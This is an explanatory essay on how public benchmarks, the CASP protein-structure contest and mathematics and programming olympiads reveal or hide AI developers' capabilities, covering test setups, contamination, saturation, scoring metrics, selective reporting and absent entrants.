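# Public comparisons of AI developers: what they reveal about capabilities, and how metrics can hide progress

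## What a comparison of AI developers measures

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are companies or laboratories that train AI models. Customers, investors, researchers and governments want to know which developers have the most capable models. Most of the public evidence comes from comparative evaluations, which are tests, contests and rankings of models from different developers. The most common kind uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly.

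Two such comparisons can give quite different results for the same developer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick them for their results. Its own run of GPQA Diamond, the one benchmark it used as a check, reproduced DeepSeek's figure, so it found no sign of misreporting there. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests.

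### Three questions in one ranking

Readers often use a single ranking to answer three questions that each need different evidence: which released model does better on the tasks tested, what the developer's best system can do, and how fast the developer is improving.

A buyer choosing between two products mostly cares which released model does better, and a well-run benchmark is direct evidence of this if its tasks resemble the buyer's own. It is harder to find out what a developer's best system can do, because the developer may have an internal model, one it uses but has not released, that outsiders normally cannot test. To judge how fast a developer is improving, an observer needs a series of dated scores on a scale where a ten-point gain means as much at the bottom as at the top.

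If a developer always holds its models back for six months before release, a table of released models will place it six months behind its actual position. The table will still show its rate of improvement correctly, because the delay shifts every point on the curve by the same amount. If the delay grows, the developer will appear to slow down even if its research continues at the same pace.

### The model and its test setup

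Before a score becomes public, someone chooses the model, test setup, budget, tasks and metric, and decides whether to publish the result. Any of these decisions can hide a model's ability, and some can raise its score for reasons that have little to do with ability.

A model's name in a table doesn't fully specify what was tested. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese developer, the agency switched off the US comparison models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is a sensible way to measure maximum ability, but customers use the public versions with safeguards on and might get less from them on tasks such as hacking exercises. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also score differently depending on which company hosts them, as the research group Epoch AI found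 when it ran several of them on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces much of this variation to mundane faults, such as hosts that cut answers short or returned errors, which the experiment counted as wrong answers.

The test setup is the software, tools, prompts and budget a model is tested with. On a coding benchmark, it includes the program that lets the model read files and run commands. According to Epoch AI, switching only this program changes the score on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking.

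Memory and processing power also affect scores. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model began to solve problems in ways the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages, so the limit affected what the test measured. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the setups are known to match. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, at about 1.5 points for five times the memory, so the 3-point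 threshold is a rough guide.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, Z.ai supplies a prompt that asks GLM-5.2 for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level, and CAISI found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without it. Evaluators comparing developers can use the same setup for every model, which is fair in an obvious sense but may suit some models badly. Tailoring the setup to each model brings out more of what it can do, but the scores then partly reflect the evaluator's effort.

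Nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to score all answers the same way, and to choose how uniform prompts and settings should be based on the purpose of the test (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, 2026). They also advise evaluators to tune prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Otherwise the prompts may be fitted to the test questions, in which case the score will overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

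### The tasks

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a well-known example. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. The usual remedy is a private test set, whose questions or answers the evaluator keeps from the public so that developers cannot train on them. In CAISI's PortBench, for example, a model must rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language, and CAISI has not published the tasks.

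Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 41.7% and Opus 4.8 at 60.7% on PortBench. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the two models were also about 12 points apart on the public SWE-bench Verified, and PortBench may demand skills that other coding tests do not.

A benchmark can also be too easy. Saturation is the state of a test on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro include tests in that state and tests that were still far from it:

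| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics, public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

Someone who saw only the mathematics row would conclude that the three developers were level. The hacking row shows that a public test can still separate models if it is hard enough.

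Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and judged 29 of them highly saturated. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.7 or above as high. A benchmark was therefore highly saturated if the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

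The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks, because Akhtar and colleagues deliberately treated large tests as much smaller than they are, counting a benchmark of 10,000 questions as one of 100. When they varied that assumption, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but fewer than a quarter stayed in the same category. They also found no protective effect from keeping questions private, though only four of their benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. They point out that saturation can be good news, since models may have truly mastered the task. Even then, the test is no longer useful for comparing developers.

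### The metric

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a reported number, such as the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt. Two other common rules are "pass@k", under which a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and a majority rule, under which only the model's most frequent answer counts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt, independent of its other attempts. The same model will score about 30% on single attempts, 83% if one success in five is enough, and 16% if at least three in five are required. A developer that wants to know whether a system can ever do something has good reason to prefer the generous rule, while a customer who needs reliability has good reason to prefer the strict one.

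Readers can also infer more from some metrics than from others. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, like finishing places in a race without the distances between runners. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing measured. An ordinal scale is enough to identify a leader, but claims about the size of a lead or the speed of progress need something closer to an interval scale, and the percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute for one.

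A developer that improves steadily will seem to slow down as its test scores approach the maximum. The statistical model that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks shows why. It assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A given gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, and on CAISI's scale, 200 points triple them. If a model solves a task half the time, 200 more points raise its odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, and its success rate to 75%. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, the same gain raises its odds from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, but its success rate only to 96%.

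Scores near the top of a benchmark also give less precise estimates of a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy calculation using a very hard mathematics test and Epoch AI's general index of capability. A score of 50% on the test locates a model on the index to within 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4 points. The calculation depends on strong simplifications, but the loss of precision follows from the way scores rise more slowly with capability as they near 100%.

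On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task. These scores are more informative than a rank, but they treat ability as one quantity. The table above suggests that V4 Pro's ability was uneven, level with Opus in school mathematics but far behind on abstract puzzles. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and different weights would have changed the eight-month lag.

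### What developers publish

When a developer releases a model, it usually announces a handful of scores and leaves out others. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which benchmarks 11 developers highlighted during 2025. They selected the developers by their standing in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and their presence in Stanford's AI Index. They went through the announcements of 139 model releases by hand and recorded every benchmark mentioned. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones.

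There was little overlap in the benchmarks developers used. Of the total, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. Developers also disagreed on what the tests were for. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or, in one case at xAI, "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had created or helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

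These percentages give every benchmark equal weight, so an obscure test that one company used once counts as much as AIME 2025. Two announcements picked at random may still share a few famous tests. The finding is also limited to what developers advertise, because Baack and colleagues read press releases and company blogs but left out research papers and model cards, the technical documents that often accompany a release. A developer may well have published a score in a paper or model card, or run the test without publishing the result.

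Comparing two developers' tables is arguably even harder than the percentages suggest. Baack and colleagues merged most variants of a metric under one benchmark name, so developers may have used different scoring rules or setups for a test counted as shared. The few tests that many developers report are also often old and popular ones. GPQA Diamond was the second most popular benchmark of 2025, and by the following spring the three models in the table above all scored between 90% and 96% on it.

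Missing scores in a table are also hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published GPQA Diamond score, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it but did not disclose the result.

The scores that developers publish seem to be mostly honest, at least where anyone has checked. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the reported ones for the top model it had tested from each of eight developers. None differed significantly; for GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, and its standard error of 2 to 3 points is too large to detect a small exaggeration. Still, it suggests that selective reporting is a bigger problem than false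 reporting.

### The case for shared tests

Despite these problems, benchmarks are useful because without them outsiders would have only the developers' own claims. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers cannot directly assess much of what they are buying and regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities, so both rely on scores as a proxy. Shared tests also give researchers a common goal and make it possible to catch errors. Epoch AI could check eight developers' figures only because all eight models had scores on the same questions.

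Keeping test questions private helps with contamination but makes the test harder to trust. Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, so readers have to take the agency's word that it tests Chinese and American models fairly. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise modeled on the SAT, the American college admission test, in which the questions stay secret but the test's makers publish what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. In a simulated market of AI developers and customers, Dave and colleagues found that private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis to investigate, since no real customers were involved.

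Independent testing is growing. Epoch AI runs benchmarks itself, with consistent and documented settings for all models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. But evaluators have not yet agreed on methods. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which CAISI, part of NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

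## Protein structure prediction: a blind contest that showed DeepMind's lead

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Laboratories can measure the shape, for example with X-rays or electron microscopes, but the work may take months or years. The order of the amino acids is much easier to read, so researchers have tried for half a century to compute the shape from it.

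In the early 1990s the field seemed to be advancing quickly, but its methods did poorly in practical use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to find out how good the methods really were. It has taken place every two years since.

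### Sealed targets, a deadline and outside assessors

CASP's organisers ask laboratories for protein structures the laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. Entrants receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and send back predicted positions for its atoms. No entrant can have trained on the answer, so the contest avoids contamination. Unlike the tasks in CAISI's PortBench, a CASP target only has to stay secret until entrants have submitted their predictions, and afterwards anyone can inspect it.

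The deadline, usually three weeks according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, stops entrants from waiting for the answer to appear in a journal or database. Some laboratories can now solve RNA and DNA structures so quickly that the organisers planned a shorter deadline for those targets in 2026.

Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. They see group numbers instead of names, so they cannot favour a friend or a famous laboratory. CASP (2026) also bars them from competing in the part of the contest they judge. It publishes all the results, so entrants cannot leave out their bad ones. The assessors may add new metrics, but where possible they also apply the old ones, so readers can see how changing the metric affects the results.

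The choice of targets still affects the scores. The organisers want proteins that are hard to predict even with the best methods, so most CASP targets are harder than the average newly solved structure. A CASP score therefore tends to understate how well a method would do on ordinary proteins.

### A score in ångströms

The contest's main metric since 1998 has been GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". An assessor's software lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can. It then counts how many amino acids, or residues, lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

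GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a prediction places 120 of them within 1 Å, 160 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and 190 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, and the score is their average, 81.25. A residue gets full credit if it is within 1 Å, half credit if it is 3 Å away, and no credit beyond 8 Å.

GDT_TS treats all errors beyond 8 Å the same, so one badly wrong stretch cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so large errors dominate it. If a prediction places 190 of 200 residues perfectly and the other 10 are 30 Å away, its root-mean-square deviation is 6.7 Å and its GDT_TS is 95. A prediction with every residue 6.7 Å out of place would have the same root-mean-square deviation but a GDT_TS of about 25.

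A biologist can interpret a GDT_TS score without knowing the other contestants' scores. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say a score of about 20 means a largely random model, 50 means the chain takes the right overall course, and 70 means the model is accurate overall and locally. Above 80, more and more of the fine detail is right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

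The figure of 95 has some independent support. In *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016) compared measured structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. Every pair scored above 95, and for most proteins even the least similar pair scored about 99. The comparison left out segments that change shape dramatically, so it probably makes experiments look somewhat more consistent than they are. Li and colleagues put the standard deviation of a GDT_TS score at no more than 0.3 points for X-ray targets and 1.23 for targets measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution and gives less certain structures. A one-point lead could therefore be real on an X-ray target but within the uncertainty on an NMR target.

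### DeepMind's entries in 2018 and 2020

Because the metric stayed the same, the organisers could plot the best scores from every round on one chart. It showed that overall progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. Progress resumed in 2018, when several leading groups used neural networks to predict the distances between residues. The best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60.

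DeepMind entered for the first time that year, with a system called AlphaFold. The official ranking added up each group's z-scores over all targets. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average entry for the same target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that on proteins with no known relative to copy from, AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the runner-up's was 36.6. The runner-up was the Zhang group, according to the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi's blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. AlphaFold won clearly as a newcomer, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues call its performance more incremental than transformational.

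In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0. The runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The 2018 and 2020 totals are not comparable, because the 2018 figure covers only the hardest category. Z-scores also depend on how well the other groups do. If every other group had doubled its accuracy in 2020, AlphaFold 2's total would have fallen even with the same predictions.

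The GDT_TS scores are much more informative about what DeepMind had achieved. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, meaning most details were right, while the second-best models were below 60. Lupas and colleagues, who were among that year's assessors, place AlphaFold 2's median in the range of experimental structures. This is a little generous by their own threshold of 95, but many individual predictions did reach it.

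The results were so good that some assessors suspected cheating. They knew the entrant only as group 427 when one of them, Nick Grishin, said at an online meeting in August 2020 that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's team could test this with a protein from a heat-loving microbe, whose structure it had been unable to work out from X-ray data for almost a decade. X-ray data alone lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, but a sufficiently accurate model can supply it. The team readily solved the structure using group 427's predictions. Cheating could not explain this, because nobody had known the structure. The other groups' models mostly had the right overall course but too many local errors to be good starting points.

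Outsiders learned from these two rounds that DeepMind had taken the lead at its first attempt, and that two years later it could predict the structures of most single proteins about as well as a laboratory could measure them. They could not tell when in those two years the jump had happened. They also learned little about DeepMind's position in other kinds of AI, such as language models.

The contest established AlphaFold 2's ability, but the scores did not show how the program worked. John Jumper, who led its development, outlined the design at the conference, but other researchers could not yet run the program, reproduce it or check which parts mattered. They could do so about eight months later, when DeepMind published the code and more than 70 pages of explanation, as the blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* describes.

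### The rounds after AlphaFold 2

DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but other groups had adapted its published method to protein complexes, which are several chains bound together. Accuracy on complexes rose greatly that year. DeepMind was still working in the field, though the list of entrants didn't show it, and in 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules.

An outsider, Elofsson of Stockholm University, entered AlphaFold 3 in the 2024 round through DeepMind's public web server because he could not install the program himself (Elofsson, 2025, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*). The server accepted only a short list of small molecules and could not take the largest targets whole, so he cut those targets into overlapping pieces and joined the results. The official evaluation left out his small-molecule predictions because he submitted them in the wrong file format.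 On single proteins, AlphaFold 3 averaged 87.1, against about 85.5 for versions of AlphaFold 2. On complexes, it beat a standard version of AlphaFold 2, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated thousands of candidate structures per target.

For single proteins, the 2024 scores were almost the same as in 2022. The organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), argues that predictions for most proteins now agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. If so, GDT_TS is saturated because of experimental error, and better software cannot raise the best scores much further.

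There was still some progress, but not every way of summarising the scores showed it. AlphaFold 3 and a public AlphaFold 2 server had the same median score, but AlphaFold 3 had a higher average because the older system did much worse on a few proteins, with a gap of more than 10 points on seven of them. For a biologist working on one of those seven, that was a large improvement.

Predictions of complexes seemed to improve a little in 2024, though the assessor thought some of the gain might come from easier targets. Because each round uses new targets, small changes between rounds are hard to interpret.

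Other tasks remained difficult. Predictions of RNA shapes were poor unless a related structure was already known, and neural networks did no better than traditional methods. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the complexes as highly challenging, especially those in which an antibody binds to its target. Each group got only about a quarter of these right.

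The 2024 ranking was also a weaker measure of the entrants' separate abilities than it appeared, because most of the successful methods contained some version of AlphaFold. The best groups did slightly better than AlphaFold alone, mainly by preparing its inputs more carefully or by generating more candidate structures and choosing among them. In 2020, too, some entrants relied on a shared tool. For the protein that Lupas's team had failed to solve, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted a structure from the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes.

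For 2026 the organisers concentrated on the tasks that had gone badly, including antibodies, RNA, small molecules and very large proteins. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result. The report is based on the supercomputing centre's own account and gives places without accuracy scores, so it does not show whether anyone can now predict antibody complexes reliably.

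### What an absence hides

When the strongest developer stays out of a contest, as DeepMind did in 2022, the contest can still show what its system can do if outsiders can use it. In 2024, without an entry from DeepMind, the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 themselves as a control on the small-molecule targets, and it comfortably beat every participating group. The ranking of entrants alone would have understated what was possible.

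No one can make this correction for a system that its developer keeps private. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent as DeepMind, announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a small-molecule benchmark, and 2.3 times as likely to produce a high-quality prediction on a set of antibody complexes. These may well be large advances, but Isomorphic ran the tests itself, and the system was still proprietary in November. CASP had categories for both tasks in 2026, so an entry would have let independent assessors check the claims on unpublished structures.

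A developer that has already won the contest gains much less from the publicity of another win than a newcomer would, as DeepMind was in 2018, so its absence is weaker evidence that it expected to lose. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind had picked protein structure as a problem on which it could show clearly whether it had succeeded, and that it then showed it had. On this account, the company had little reason to come back. By August 2026 it had dissolved the dedicated team.

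Commercial secrecy is another possible reason to stay out. DeepMind at first withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3, the numbers needed to run the model. Its head of AI science said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's drug business, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. A developer might therefore be absent because it has fallen behind, lost interest or built something too valuable to show, and the ranking looks the same in all three cases. The winning score shows what at least one group can do, but absent developers may be able to do better.

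### Why general-purpose AI has no CASP

CASP measures ability clearly because biologists agree on the question, a physical measurement supplies the answer, and laboratories keep producing new structures. The results are much harder to interpret in parts of the contest that lack these advantages. For example, many proteins and RNA molecules switch between several shapes, and an experiment may capture only some of them. In 2024 the closest prediction for one piece of RNA from HIV lay between two shapes that laboratories had observed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not say whether this prediction was a mistake or a real shape that nobody had seen.

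This difficulty arises in most of the work that general-purpose AI does. Two competent lawyers may disagree about which of two draft contracts is better, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. Even when an answer can be checked, as with software that either runs or crashes, people must decide which tasks to include in a test and how much each should count. GDT_TS also involves choices, such as its four distance cutoffs, but they concern a quantity that every entrant is trying to get right.

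New questions also take a lot of work to produce. The 2024 round needed 56 research groups in 15 countries to supply 101 targets, and those groups were already measuring the structures for their own research. Few other fields produce a regular supply of hard questions whose answers exist but are still unpublished. For language models, the closest equivalents are mathematics and programming contests, which offer new problems with checkable answers but cover only a small part of what customers use the models for.

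## Mathematics and programming contests entered with unreleased models

The best-known mathematics contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has taken place almost every year since 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants who have not yet started university. They have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems are new each year, so a model that attempts them straight after the exam cannot have memorised the answers.

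### The 2025 olympiad

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with models the public could not use. The year before, two specialised DeepMind systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the computation took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that in 2025 DeepMind instead used an advanced version of its language model Gemini. It worked in ordinary language, solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, and scored 35 points. The IMO's coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'.

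OpenAI also scored 35, on the same five problems, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the company had not entered the contest. Its researchers gave the problems to an experimental model themselves. One of them, Alexander Wei, said the model had followed the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access, in a statement reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and agreed on the scores.

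Only Google's result was therefore official. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal because its markers had not used the official guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection had some force. The threshold for gold that year was 35 points, exactly OpenAI's score, so one more lost point would have put it below gold. But OpenAI posted its proofs online, where any mathematician could mark them.

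The IMO officially confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but it did not check the model or how Google had run it. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Google's own account of the test conditions, as they did with OpenAI. A more important difference between the two is that OpenAI could have kept quiet about a bad result, because nobody was expecting it to announce a result at all.

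The two companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. GDN Online reported that the IMO had asked the developers it was working with to publish on 28 July. OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, and Google followed on Monday 21 July. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company had respected the organisers' original request to let experts verify the results and students receive their acclaim first. Google's announcement came a week before 28 July, but *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes the Monday date as the IMO's request. The dispute matters little for comparing the companies' abilities, because announcing two days earlier doesn't show that OpenAI's research was two days ahead.

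### How far ahead of the public models they were

The contest revealed an ability that customers could not yet buy. Tomorrow's World Today (2025) reports that researchers gave the same problems to several released models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-4, and none scored above 13. Anyone comparing only released models that July would have badly underestimated both developers.

OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Google promised its model first to selected testers and then to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. By 17 September those subscribers had a "lightweight version" (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). It was not the system that had won the medal. The first public model of full medal strength is hard to date, but the wait was at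 most about a year, because several released models had scored full marks on the 2026 problems by the end of July 2026.

The scores did not reflect one possible sign of progress. On the sixth and hardest problem, OpenAI's model replied that it had no answer instead of inventing a proof, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. A blank page and a confident but worthless proof both get 0 points at the olympiad, but the blank page is much better for a mathematician who might otherwise spend days looking for the mistake. This was only one problem, so it does not show that the model usually said so when it could not find a solution.

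### The 2025 programming finals

In September both developers announced results on the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of university students write programs to solve problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the gold-medal level. Breuer adds that it solved one problem that no university team solved.

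Marking is less contentious here than at the olympiad, because the judges run each program on test cases and it either passes or fails. Google's and OpenAI's systems had tied at the olympiad, but Google's solved fewer problems at the finals. OpenAI's perfect score gives only a lower limit on what its system could do, because it doesn't show whether the system would have solved a thirteenth, harder problem.

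### The 2026 olympiad

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced scores of 100% at the olympiad in Shanghai, where only 7 of the 666 human contestants had perfect papers. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, a report from the news agency AFP, identifies the systems as Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the organisers marked the submissions.

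*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three models in its family and was still in beta.

Neither report names an American developer among the official entrants. Both appeared within days of the contest, and AFP expected more announcements, so the reports may omit an American entrant. The public American results came from unofficial tests. Anthropic gave the problems to its model Claude Opus 5 and reported a score of 42 out of 42. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, tested four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the American startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and said all four got full marks.

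OpenAI and Google, like DeepMind after its success at CASP, had little to gain from another win, especially in a contest that their competitors' public models could also complete. If the American companies did stay away, that was probably the reason, rather than an expectation of failure. Their absence leaves a gap in the evidence, because outsiders can check much less in an investor's LinkedIn post than in an officially marked paper.

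### The ceiling

Once several systems score 42, the olympiad can no longer rank them. The table shows how three models that scored 42 in 2026 did on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran the olympiad test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | IMO 2026 | Who marked the proofs | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers | 76.8% (preview version) |
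| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Anthropic, using AI models and human experts | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline, using AI models | 92.5% |

The figure for Xiaohongshu's model comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, and the other two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Xiaohongshu's model failed these puzzles more than twice as often as either of the others, although all three were equal at the olympiad.

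The three models may be equally good at mathematics and differ only in other skills, such as solving abstract puzzles, but six problems are too few to tell. Suppose one system solves 97% of olympiad problems and another solves 99.5%. If the problems are equally hard and independent, the weaker system has a 0.97⁶, or 83%, chance of getting all six right, and the stronger one has a 0.995⁶, or 97%, chance. Both will get perfect scores about four times in five, even though the stronger system has six times the odds of solving any given problem. On CAISI's scale, that is a gap of about 330 points, well above the 199 points between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

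Systems can also tie without reaching the maximum score. In 2025 both developers solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was much harder than the others. One of them may have been much closer to solving it, but the contest had no problem of intermediate difficulty that could have separated them.

A medal is an even coarser measure than a score because the threshold for gold changes, from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems, enough for gold that year but five points below the 2025 threshold. The 2026 problems may have been harder, so it is hard to say which year's gold was the greater achievement.

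### What a medal leaves undisclosed

Computing cost is the most obvious omission. Cline found that DeepSeek V4 Flash's run cost 12 cents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 points, but its best run cost about $17.20, according to Plushcap's summary of *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. Fable 5 is far ahead on points, but the DeepSeek model is ahead by a factor of about 140 on gold medals per dollar. One company ran the test and used AI models as judges, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a marking error is unlikely to explain such a large difference in cost.

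The 2025 announcements did not give comparable figures. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so the time limit does not mean that the models worked under the same constraints as the students. Luong and Lockhart say that Gemini explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering, but they do not say how many or at what cost. Brown confirmed that OpenAI's model used extra computing power during the test but did not share the technical details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

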